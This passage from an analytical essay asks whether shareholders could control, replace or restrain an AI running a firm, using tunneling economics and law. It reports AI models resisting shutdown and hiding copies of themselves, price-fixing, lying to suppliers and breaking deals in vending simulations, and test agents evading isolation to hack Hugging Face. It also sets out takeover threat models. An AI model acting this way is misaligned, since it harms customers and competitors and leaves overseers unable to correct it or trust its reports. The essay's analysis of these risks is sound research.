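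The AI could also refuse to hand over passwords, or hide copies of itself on the company's machines. Having more AI suppliers to choose from would not solve this, because a new system cannot take over accounts that the old one will not release. The owners would need people or an outside company to hold the passwords and backups and be able to cut off the AI's computing power. Much of Alder's dependence on the system would also remain, however competitive the market was.

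### What developers have done with their own systems

Developers sometimes hold back systems they have already built. In February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it maliciously. It published a much smaller version at once and larger ones in stages, then released the full model that November, less than nine months after first withholding it.

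Alder would be in a weaker position than OpenAI because it would be removing a system that already ran its factories. OpenAI withheld a model that no customer yet relied on, and it had engineers who knew how the model worked. The decision to withhold GPT-2 also doesn't show that shareholders can make a company give up an AI, because OpenAI made that decision itself.

A developer's power to withdraw a system could even add to Alder's problems. KKR Financial warned investors that it might not find a suitable replacement if its manager ended the contract. Similarly, if Quill withdrew its model for safety reasons, Alder would lose its management at a time it did not choose.

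However, there is evidence that people hand over a great deal of work to AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has said that Claude writes much of the company's code, though an outside auditor might well give a different account.

It also describes how much work Claude does, not how much of that work the humans understand, so it reveals little about *q* in the factory example. If Anthropic's engineers can judge most of the code, they may have kept most of the real authority. To find out, one would need to know how often they reject Claude's work and whether they catch errors deliberately planted in it. Even then, people who build AI models for a living are probably better at supervising one than the directors of a pump company would be.

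Researchers have also run tests in which some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The tests show that models can resist shutdown in an artificial setting, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary firm, or whether they would succeed against owners who controlled the passwords and computing resources.

Alder could learn more from a rehearsal. It could hand one factory to a rival system for a month, without help from the current AI, and record what went wrong and what it cost. If production fell by only 2%, the owners could credibly threaten to switch. If the factory stopped, they would know that their contractual right to dismiss the AI was worth much less than it had seemed. The rehearsal would not test everything, since the current AI would still be negotiating with suppliers and managing the company's cash. The owners would also have to pay for it while the AI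 was performing well, when they would see the least reason to do so.

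## Whether the AI has interests of its own and a way to serve them

Owners who cannot replace an AI lose little if it has no goals except theirs. The Lunds cost Alder's other shareholders money because the family has its own uses for the company's funds. To do similar damage, an AI would have to value something other than the owners' return and be able to use Alder's money to get it.

### The inequality without shares

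In the stake inequality, *B* > *aC*, the decision-maker's own share of the cost provides the restraint. Even at the top of a three-level pyramid, the Lunds bear $125,000 of every $1 million that Alder loses. For an AI with no shares, *aC* is zero however large *C* is, so the condition becomes

*B* > 0.

The AI would spend $1 million of Alder's money on something it barely cared about, and would spend $10 million just as readily. The threat of punishment changes the condition to *B* > *pL*, but the damage to Alder still doesn't affect the AI's decision unless the penalty rises with it.

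However, if an AI gets no private benefit from anything, *B* = 0 for every purchase, and its lack of a stake does the owners no harm. A human executive without shares would still want an easier life, but an AI might not.

Training can also provide some of the restraint that comes from owning a stake. Suppose the developer trains the AI to care about Alder's profit, although the AI receives none of it, and the AI gives a weight *m* to each dollar the owners lose. It then takes a benefit only if *B* > *mC*. With *m* = 0.5, it would be as restrained as a family that owned half the company. But *m* is not recorded where anyone can look it up, as *a* is in the share register, and it may change in situations that the training did not cover.

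### Paying the AI in shares

Alder's board could set aside 50,000 shares for the AI, the same 5% that the old chief executive held. A human would have to hold them on its behalf. The shares would restrain the AI only if it wanted something money can buy, and they would also give it $150,000 a year in dividends to spend on it.

They would not prevent the most likely kind of loss either. Suppose the AI wants computing power for a project of its own. It spends $1 million of Alder's money and gets $1 million worth of computing, but its shares lose only $50,000 in value. As with the Lunds' foundry, no stake below 100% deters a straight transfer.

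A lawful income might still help if the AI wanted little. If $100,000 of computing a year satisfied it, the dividends would cover that and it would have no reason to take more. But if an AI needs resources whatever its goal, as Arbel and colleagues expect, one with an open-ended goal would never have enough computing. Not every purchase of computing would be suspect, because an AI that cared only about Alder's profit would also buy computing to help it sell pumps.

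In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded goods for their users, and one user let an agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and bought them. The choice looks more like a guess at what would make a charming gift than something the agent wanted, and it would be rash to infer an AI's interests from purchases like this.

### Four ways to lose $1 million

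Suppose Alder spent $1 million more on castings last year than it should have. It could have done so for any of four reasons, and the accounts would look much the same in each case.

| Failure | What happened at Alder | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The AI misread demand and ordered castings nobody needed | Mistakes in many directions, with no regular winner |
| Yielding to outsiders | A supplier talked the AI into a higher price | Money going to whoever asks most persuasively |
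| Pursuing a badly specified goal | The AI's reward counted prompt deliveries, so it paid extra for speed | Better scores on the measure and worse returns for the owners |
| Diverting value on purpose | The AI overpaid a firm it favoured, or bought things for its own project | The same beneficiary each time, and smaller losses when the AI expects an inspection |

Only deliberate diversion is tunneling. Better tools and training may cure incompetence, limits on the AI's authority reduce what an outsider can talk it into, and a bad goal needs rewriting. Approval votes and fairness review are mainly useful against deliberate diversion, so owners who misdiagnose the failure will choose the wrong protection.

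A badly specified goal can also make the accounts look better for a while. An AI whose only goal is this year's profit may cheat customers or fix prices with competitors, and the owners may be pleased with the results until the firm is sued.

### A shop in an office

The AI developer Anthropic ran a very small but real business of this kind with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

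The shop lost money. Employees goaded the AI into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a longer phase with newer models. The AI could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most useful changes.

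Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite this supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

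The shopkeeper was also careless about who was in charge. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had voted on a name for the AI chief executive. After a further suggestion, it announced that a human colleague called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to take back control. Persuasion alone led to the announcement, whereas a hostile bidder for Alder would have to buy shares to gain control.

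These are mostly cases of incompetence and of yielding to outsiders. Money went to whichever customer pushed hardest, so there was no equivalent of the Lunds' foundry. But yielding and having an interest are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the AI gave some weight to pleasing customers apart from the shop's profit, which puts *B* above zero even though the AI kept nothing for itself.

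### Larger shops

Andon Labs has since run bigger operations. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales and more than 500 human users. The company monitored the machines for deception and attempts to gain power as well as ordinary mistakes.

In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It hired employees but mishandled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. One of those orders was for candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves,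 according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), while Luna sets prices and deals with suppliers.

Over-ordering is incompetence, but some of Luna's other conduct is harder to classify. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, reports that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, watched its employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The lies are worrying for owners who depend on an AI's account of the business, but none of these reports describes Luna sending money anywhere for its own purposes.

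Owners could also struggle to tell whether an AI had made a mistake or was following a plan. The news-summary site Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another of Andon's agents, lost money on an event for "strategic exposure". This could be sensible marketing or an excuse, and human executives have used the phrase for both.

### The record in simulation

Simulations can be repeated without anyone losing real money. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an AI runs a simulated vending business for a year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism. In a competitive version called Arena, where several AIs have machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to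 fix prices.

Later models did not become steadily better or worse behaved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, and earned less money than they did. Andon Labs had also caught those earlier models in deception and attempts to gain power, but found neither in Opus 4.8.

Some of it came back in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs reported on less than two weeks later. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

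In the latest results, from the end of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and finished with a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Andon's count as reported by TechFeed. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

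This conduct is alarming, but it is not tunneling, because the money stayed in the business and the AI was trying to maximise the balance, its assigned goal in the benchmark. Customers, suppliers and competitors bore the losses. The conduct fits the table's category of pursuing a badly specified goal, since a real owner would want profit without the fraud and the antitrust fines. Alder's shareholders would have more reason to worry about prosecution than about money being diverted to a secret foundry.

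Cheating didn't always bring higher profits, either. Fable 5 was the only one of the three systems in Arena to propose price-fixing, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If honest systems can win, owners who choose an AI by its profits won't necessarily end up with a dishonest one, though the Opus 5 result suggests they sometimes will.

### Where an AI could send the money

The Lunds need a company of their own to receive Alder's money, but an AI that wanted more computing power could buy it in Alder's name, and every invoice would be genuine. It could also start more copies of itself than the work required. The copies would appear in the accounts as an ordinary cost, and an outsider couldn't tell that some were useless to Alder without knowing what each one was doing.

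Another possible destination is an AI-run firm, but the AI would need some reason to prefer it. Laurito and co-authors (2025) tested for such a preference by showing language models two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the machine-written version more often than human judges did.

Preferring machine-written prose is very different from being loyal to other AIs. Suppose Alder's AI compares 200 pairs of equally good bids, each pair with one from a human-run supplier and one from an AI-run supplier, and picks the AI-run supplier 60% of the time. AI-run suppliers then win 120 contracts instead of 100, but Alder loses nothing at first because the bids are equally good. It starts to lose money when the favoured suppliers realise they can charge more. Human-run suppliers could respond by having an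 AI write their bids, but this would work only if Alder's AI was favouring the writing style and not the AI-run suppliers themselves.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by having an AI rewrite the human-run supplier's bid and a person rewrite the AI-run supplier's. If the choices made by Alder's AI depended on the wording, the fault would be poor judgement, and Alder could fix it by putting every bid into a standard form. If they depended on the supplier, Alder would need the rules for related-party transactions. Investigators could also use the method that Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan applied to Indian business groups. When demand for pumps unexpectedly rises, they could check whether part of Alder's windfall appears as profit at suppliers that run on the same model.

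The vending simulations show little sign of solidarity among AIs. Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and, TechFeed reports, did not reveal this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. In Andon's June trials, Opus 4.8 accepted Fable 5's invitations to fix prices and GPT-5.5 never did. The two that colluded came from the same developer, but Opus 4.8 may have been more willing than GPT-5.5 to collude with any partner.

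### Agents that took risks for one another

An incident in July 2026 provides stronger evidence of cooperation. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

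OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Some acted as managers. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed its assignments further down.

Many of the agents had exercises that were accidentally impossible. They had found a way to produce the required answer without solving the exercise, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how this scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

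That motive fits a badly specified goal better than a private interest. The agents pursued a passing score long after it had stopped measuring what OpenAI wanted. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments to benefit the rest of the group, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own exercises. Others recruited agents that were nearly out of time to run these experiments, sometimes putting them under considerable pressure.

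A decision-maker that gives up its own score for others seems to value something besides its assigned goal, but it may value it very little. Suppose an agent can give up its 2% chance of passing to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, which adds up to three expected passes. It will volunteer if it cares about another agent's pass even 1% as much as its own, since 3 × 0.01 is more than 0.02. The agents that recruiters approached often believed they had already lost their chance, so they gave up almost nothing by helping.

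Alder's AI would also lose nothing by spending Alder's money, so a slight inclination to help the AI that runs Birch Metals could be enough to make it overpay for castings. But the agents at OpenAI faced a common obstacle, whereas Alder and Birch are on opposite sides of a sale. In the vending simulations, where one AI's sale was another's loss, agents betrayed each other. Whether Alder's AI would behave like the agents in July or like Opus 5 may depend on whether its developer rewarded it for Alder's profit or for something both firms could achieve together, such as a large volume of trade.

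The investigation was unusually well documented but had clear limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't test the main model involved, and their remit didn't cover how its training had produced the behaviour. One of them later called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal article for Planned Obsolescence. A reader of that article offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful for doing so.

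### What would count as an interest

Developers' own assessments are more reassuring than Andon's. TechFeed reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5 on 25 July 2026, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon published its account of the eleven broken agreements five days later. Both findings could be accurate, because a model may deceive less than its predecessors in standard audits and still lie when it is competing for money. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models appearing honest, though it did publish the embarrassing results of its own shop.

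Defenders of the models can add that Opus 5 had no real customers to hurt, and that people who cheat in board games don't necessarily embezzle from their employers. A model may take the lack of real customers into account, as Fable 5 did when it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that AI models separate a test from real work as reliably as people separate a video game from life. The July incident somewhat supports his reply, because the agents there did real damage during a test.

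Staged tests are also weaker evidence when the experimenter supplies the motive. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models misbehaved after learning that they would be replaced, and regard such results as evidence that AI systems can develop goals nobody gave them. But the scenarios set up the conflict, and a model trained on many stories about threatened machines may act out the expected ending. That would be dangerous in a real firm too, but it would differ from a goal that the AI has in every job.

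If an AI has a lasting interest, its conduct should reflect that interest in very different situations. So far, observed conduct has varied between models and even within a single run. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it to a competitor. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators looking for the cause of such behaviour to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it. The answer would help show whether the behaviour was likely to recur elsewhere.

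Alder's owners could test more directly whether the AI has an interest of its own by giving copies of it more computing than a job needs and letting them return the rest for a refund to Alder. If the copies kept the surplus, the owners could raise the refund until the copies returned it. The refund at that point would show roughly how much of the owners' money the AI would give up for an hour of computing. The owners would have to repeat the test with different jobs and wording, with and without visible monitoring, and after every update.

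If the results were consistent, the owners would know what to guard and how large a penalty might deter the AI. If the results changed with the wording, a stake or a penalty would be of little use, because both depend on the AI's preferences staying the same.

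## Whether law protects owners who have no bargaining power

Approval votes, fairness review and exit rights restrain a controller only because someone more powerful enforces them. If a court orders the Lunds to repay $8 million to Alder and they refuse, court officers can seize the foundry. Suppose Alder's owners cannot replace their AI, and it has its own uses for their money. The same remedies would protect the owners only if courts and regulators could force the AI, or whoever carries out its decisions, to comply.

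### Why insiders pay dividends

Outside shareholders give a firm their money, cannot verify what it earns, and usually have no right to a dividend. Myers (2000), in *Outside Equity*, explains why the insiders who run the firm pay them anyway. In his model, investors cannot stop insiders from taking the firm's cash, but they have an enforceable right to its assets. So each year the insiders pay a dividend just large enough to persuade investors to leave the assets in place for another year.

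Suppose Alder produces $8 million a year, forever, for its owners and its AI to divide. Investors can earn 8% elsewhere, so the whole stream is worth $100 million. Let *R* be what the owners would recover if they took the firm back. If they wait a year instead, they receive a dividend *d* and can still take *R* at the end of it. With a return of *r* available elsewhere, they will wait if

*d* + *R* ≥ (1 + *r*)*R*,

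which means that *d* must be at least *rR*.

| What the owners could recover | Smallest dividend that satisfies them | Left for the AI to spend |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $7.2 million a year | $0.8 million a year |
| $70 million | $5.6 million a year | $2.4 million a year |
| $40 million | $3.2 million a year | $4.8 million a year |
| $10 million | $0.8 million a year | $7.2 million a year |
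| Nothing | Nothing | $8 million a year |

Alder makes the same pumps at the same profit in every row, and the owners hold the same shares, but in the last row those shares are worthless. The owners don't carry out their threat in any row, so a long record of dividends shows only that the threat has been credible so far.

The owners can recover less than the firm's full value partly because acting together is expensive. Lambrecht and Myers (2010), in *A Lintner Model of Payout and Managerial Rents*, add that shareholders who remove the managers may also lose the managers' specialised knowledge. Replacing Alder's AI would cost $30 million, which puts its owners in the $70 million row even if every court rules for them. They would recover even less if more of Alder's value came to depend on methods that only the AI understood.

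Managers in the 2010 model also smooth their own income, which requires them to smooth dividends too. If shareholders could recover 80% of the firm, managers who wanted an extra $1 in a bad year would have to borrow $5 and pay shareholders the other $4. A steady dividend is therefore poor evidence that a business is doing well.

Owners who see their position weakening can demand compensation. If the $70 million were about to fall to $69 million, they would need a dividend of $6.6 million to wait, so payouts could rise while the owners' power declined. If it were about to fall to $60 million, they would need $15.6 million, nearly twice what Alder produces, so they should take the firm back at once. The AI could not persuade them to wait by promising larger dividends later, because *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2004) assumes that such promises do not bind.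 But owners who failed to notice the change would accept their usual $5.6 million and end up in a much worse row.

Human insiders also need some protection from owners. If investors could seize everything at any time, few managers would put their own money or years of effort into a firm. Myers (1998), in *Outside Equity Financing*, argues that going public can be efficient because it reduces outsiders' power, as long as insiders keep the right incentives. An AI whose effort did not depend on such incentives would not need this protection.

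This analysis relies on the 2004 paper's assumption that managers can capture a firm's cash but not its capital, because the law protects investors' property. If that protection failed, *R* would be zero even if the AI were cheap to replace. The law can also give owners more than the right to take back their assets.

### A veto for Israeli shareholders

Israel gave minority shareholders a new power in 2011 without giving them more shares. Before then, if a controller or a controller's relative worked as an executive or director of a listed company, pay above a low statutory amount needed the approval of a third of the minority. One approval lasted indefinitely. The reform raised the threshold to a majority of the minority and required new approval every three years. It also covered other related-party transactions outside the ordinary course of business.

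Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2020), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, used hand-collected data from 2008 to 2015 to compare pay before and after the reform for 4,922 executives at 554 companies. Nearly every company had a controller, and about a quarter of the executives were controllers or their relatives. The other executives served as the comparison group because their pay needed no minority approval before the reform and no binding minority approval after it. The study also compared each executive's pay with his or her own earlier pay, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent or education.

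Controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than they would have without the reform. Their median pay stayed at about one million shekels ($250,000), so the estimate includes raises they missed as well as cuts they took. Some cuts were large. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the vote, and his total pay fell by 26%. The chair of a mobile phone holding company gave up 83% of his pay.

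The share of controlling owners and their relatives who dropped off their company's list of highest-paid executives each year rose from about 6% to between 9% and 12%, often after a deadline for approval had passed. About 50 of them stayed in their jobs for little or no pay. Unrelated managers replaced about 30 more, which had almost never happened before.

The evidence from Israel is stronger than the evidence from Delaware, because a Delaware controller chooses whether to give the minority a vote and may do so only for deals it expects to win. Israeli controllers had no choice about the deadline. Pay fell by about 20% at companies whose deadline came in 2011, which had the least time to prepare.

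The estimate shrinks to between 5% and 8% among the two best-paid executives at each company, and the lower figure could easily be due to chance. Fried and colleagues also found no significant rise in market value relative to assets at firms where controllers took cuts, which is unsurprising because 15% of an average controller's pay was about $60,000 a year. Among 108 larger companies, the value of other related-party transactions fell by about half relative to assets, which suggests that controllers did not replace lost pay with other deals. However, the legal scholar Amir Licht has argued that Israeli courts became more lenient about such deals in these years, in which case controllers could have taken more through fewer of them.

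The state gave minority shareholders their veto, which depended on other rules that were already working. Listed companies had to publish the pay of their top executives by name. The law defined who counted as a controller, and presumed that a 25% holder was one unless someone else held half the shares. Someone had to exclude the controller's shares from the count, and controllers had to believe that they could not pay themselves anyway after losing the vote. Fried and colleagues do not measure enforcement directly, but executives who resign or work for nothing after a missed deadline presumably think the vote is binding.

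Alder's owners could have a similar veto over the AI's computing budget. If they rejected the budget and the AI kept buying, a court could order the bank to stop the payments and the data centre to cut off the machines. The order would work as long as the bank and the data centre obeyed the court rather than the AI. The owners would also need a legislature willing to give them the veto. Israel's controllers ran nearly every listed company in the study, but they could not stop a law that cut their pay.

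### Taxpayers and retirees

If AIs outcompete people at almost all work, people will live on dividends, rents and taxes, and will depend on the laws that enforce those payments. Optimists think AIs would obey these laws because doing so would be in their interest. Similarly, an American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly a fifth of it to support old people, most of them strangers. Few would volunteer the money, but they pay because the alternatives are breaking the law or leaving a country where they are doing well.

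On this view, AIs would have similar reasons to stay. Humans start out owning the computing power, factories and power stations, and they have the money to buy what AIs produce. AI-run firms could in theory build a separate economy in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories from their existing owners. Firms that left would lose out to those that stayed. In Salib and Goldstein's game of repeated trade, AIs have much the same reason to remain peaceful.

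This argument has a limit. Suppose an AI-run firm would earn $100 million a year within the legal order and $70 million outside it. It will accept taxes and other transfers of up to $30 million. If it learns to build its own factories and could earn $95 million outside, the most that humans can collect falls to $5 million. Optimists accept that the burden must stay bearable, since human taxpayers would also leave if the rate were 99% or if they could not legally work. They therefore want light regulation and want people to honour their contracts with AIs. They also worry that strict countries would drive AI firms to places with no monitoring and hardly any taxes.

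But as in Myers's calculation, the payment depends on what the recipients can withhold, and light regulation does not stop what they can withhold from shrinking.

Retirees also have protections that humans might lack. They vote, they have working children, and nearly every taxpayer expects to become one of them, whereas an AI will never grow old and need a human's pension. The cost of supporting humans does matter, though. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as the entire economy produces today, and AIs might pay it with little thought. But humans could also have left more forest to chimpanzees with little sacrifice, and chimpanzees had no way to make them do it.

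### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Critics of the optimists doubt that humans would keep enough political power to collect even a small tax. They say it is hard to find any group that kept its political power after losing all its economic power, and cite the European aristocracy, which lost both. The optimists point out that American laws written for a country of farms now govern Apple. The critics answer that Apple and the government both still depend on human workers, whose share of national income has been fairly stable for more than a century.

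The historical claim is too strong if it covers protection as well as power. Many states protect children and severely disabled people, who have little economic power, but the people with power are related to them or can imagine being in their place. Alder's shareholders might also accept losing power if they still grew richer, although they would then have no way to object if the terms got worse.

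In a more detailed version of the critics' argument, humans could lose influence without any AI planning it. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they could not run without people. As AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for work, decisions, art and even companionship, these institutions have less reason to serve people. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little to gain from representing its citizens.

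Suppose a government raises 70% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. If it treats them so badly that a tenth of them stop working or emigrate, it loses 7% of its revenue. Once that share has fallen to 5%, the same response costs it 0.5%. By then, the government might also need fewer human soldiers and officials, and could use AI to watch or persuade the rest.

Each change makes the next one easier. If Alder keeps human managers while its rivals do not, it loses customers. The rivals use their higher profits to influence public opinion and lobby for favorable rules, which help them replace more people. Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but the state is under the same pressure from other states. An AI that did exactly what its developer wanted would not stop this, because the pressure comes from competition between firms and between governments.

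Israel's veto is inconclusive evidence because the country's controlling owners were rich but few, and the government still needed the work and votes of everyone else. Norway is a slightly closer comparison, since it has stayed a democracy for decades while collecting large oil revenues. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, courts and army. The critics' mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet been able to observe it at full strength.

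### Shares against a much stronger party

Some people expect shares in AI companies to become valuable enough to exchange for planets or whole galaxies. Others think it absurd that shares would count for anything by then, because ownership is an entry in a government database and matters only because a state will use force to defend it. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had more military power and took it. On this view, a vastly more capable AI would likewise have no reason to step down because a board could prove who owned the firm.

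Such an AI might be able to take people's property legally, by persuading them to sign it away in contracts that courts would uphold.

Shares might be worthless under a hostile AI, and a benevolent one might not protect shareholders either. If it cared about everyone, it would have no obvious reason to preserve the wealth distribution that happened to exist when it took charge, so owning shares might not matter.

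That leaves out an AI that follows its developer's published rules, including a rule to obey national law, as a good remote employee would. Governments and rich shareholders would help write those rules and would mostly want to keep the existing order. Property could then survive because nobody with the power to abolish it wanted to. Sceptics reply that present systems still cheat on programming tasks despite such rules, and that rules written for chat assistants may fail in a system with far more freedom. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while recognising that it was unethical support the sceptics.

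### Many AIs and one legal order

The comparison with the Aztecs assumes a single overwhelming power. If there were many AIs, each would be weak compared with the rest combined, as every person is today. People seldom worry that the millions of others around them will join together to rob them, because those others also want the law to protect their own property. AIs might defend a common system of property for the same reason. Countries often respect borders because they would lose more from a war than they would gain.

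It is less clear why such a system would have to include humans. Suppose ten equally rich AIs hold 70% of all property and humans hold 30%. If the AIs seized the human share and divided it equally, each would go from 7% of the total to 10%. But having broken the rule once, they might break it again. Let *p* be the chance that the seizure later costs any one of them everything it has. Seizure pays only if

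10(1 − *p*) > 7,

or when *p* is below 30%. The threshold always equals the human share of property. If ownership slowly leaked away until humans held only 1%, the AIs would seize it only if they thought the risk to themselves was below 1%. Being poor would give humans some safety, because they would hardly be worth robbing.

Everything then depends on *p*, which could be very small. "Do not take from other AIs" is as clear a rule as "do not take from anyone". A registry would show which property belonged to AIs and which to humans, so no AI would need to fear that the others would mistake it for a human.

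Robbing human owners would be riskier for the AIs if some AIs were weaker than others. A weak AI that saw strong ones rob humans might expect to be next, and could join other weak AIs to defend existing property rights. Mixed ownership would also help protect humans. If humans and AIs held shares in the same firms, used the same banks and relied on the same courts, cancelling the humans' claims could cast doubt on the AIs' claims too. Human shareholders might therefore be safer if AIs could also own shares in Alder, even though an AI running Alder would then have somewhere to send the firm's money.

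It is also not yet known whether AIs would support a common order even among themselves. They broke agreements with one another in the vending simulations, but no court there could enforce them.

### Evidence for each side

Both sides expect an AI-run firm to pay its taxes and obey judges while humans control the banks, the electricity and the police, so seeing one do so today tells us very little. Researchers could learn more from cases in which the AI would gain by disobeying. They could place copies of Alder's AI in simulated disputes and let them evade a judgement, varying the gain and the chance of getting caught. If the copies complied even when evasion was profitable and safe, something other than the threat of punishment would be making them obey the law. If they complied only under threat, the rewards and penalties that the optimists rely on would have to stay strong forever.

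Dividends could also provide evidence. On Myers's account, AI-run firms that are harder to take back should pay out a smaller share of their earnings. If the cost of replacing Alder's AI rose from $30 million to $80 million and the owners still received $5.6 million a year, the law or the AI's training would be protecting their payout where their threat no longer could. A falling payout would support the critics, unless the firm was investing more.

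The critics predict that governments will neglect citizens as AI profits replace wages in the tax base. Researchers could test this by comparing benefits, voting rights and the courts' independence in countries where the tax base shifts quickly and in similar countries where it shifts slowly. The optimists would have strong evidence if a legislature in one of the fast-shifting countries passed a veto like Israel's despite objections from AI-run firms, and the firms then obeyed it.

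The clearest evidence against the optimists would be owners winning judgements against AI-run firms but being unable to collect the money. By then, those owners would be close to the bottom row of the dividend table, so they would have done better to act when payouts first began to fall.
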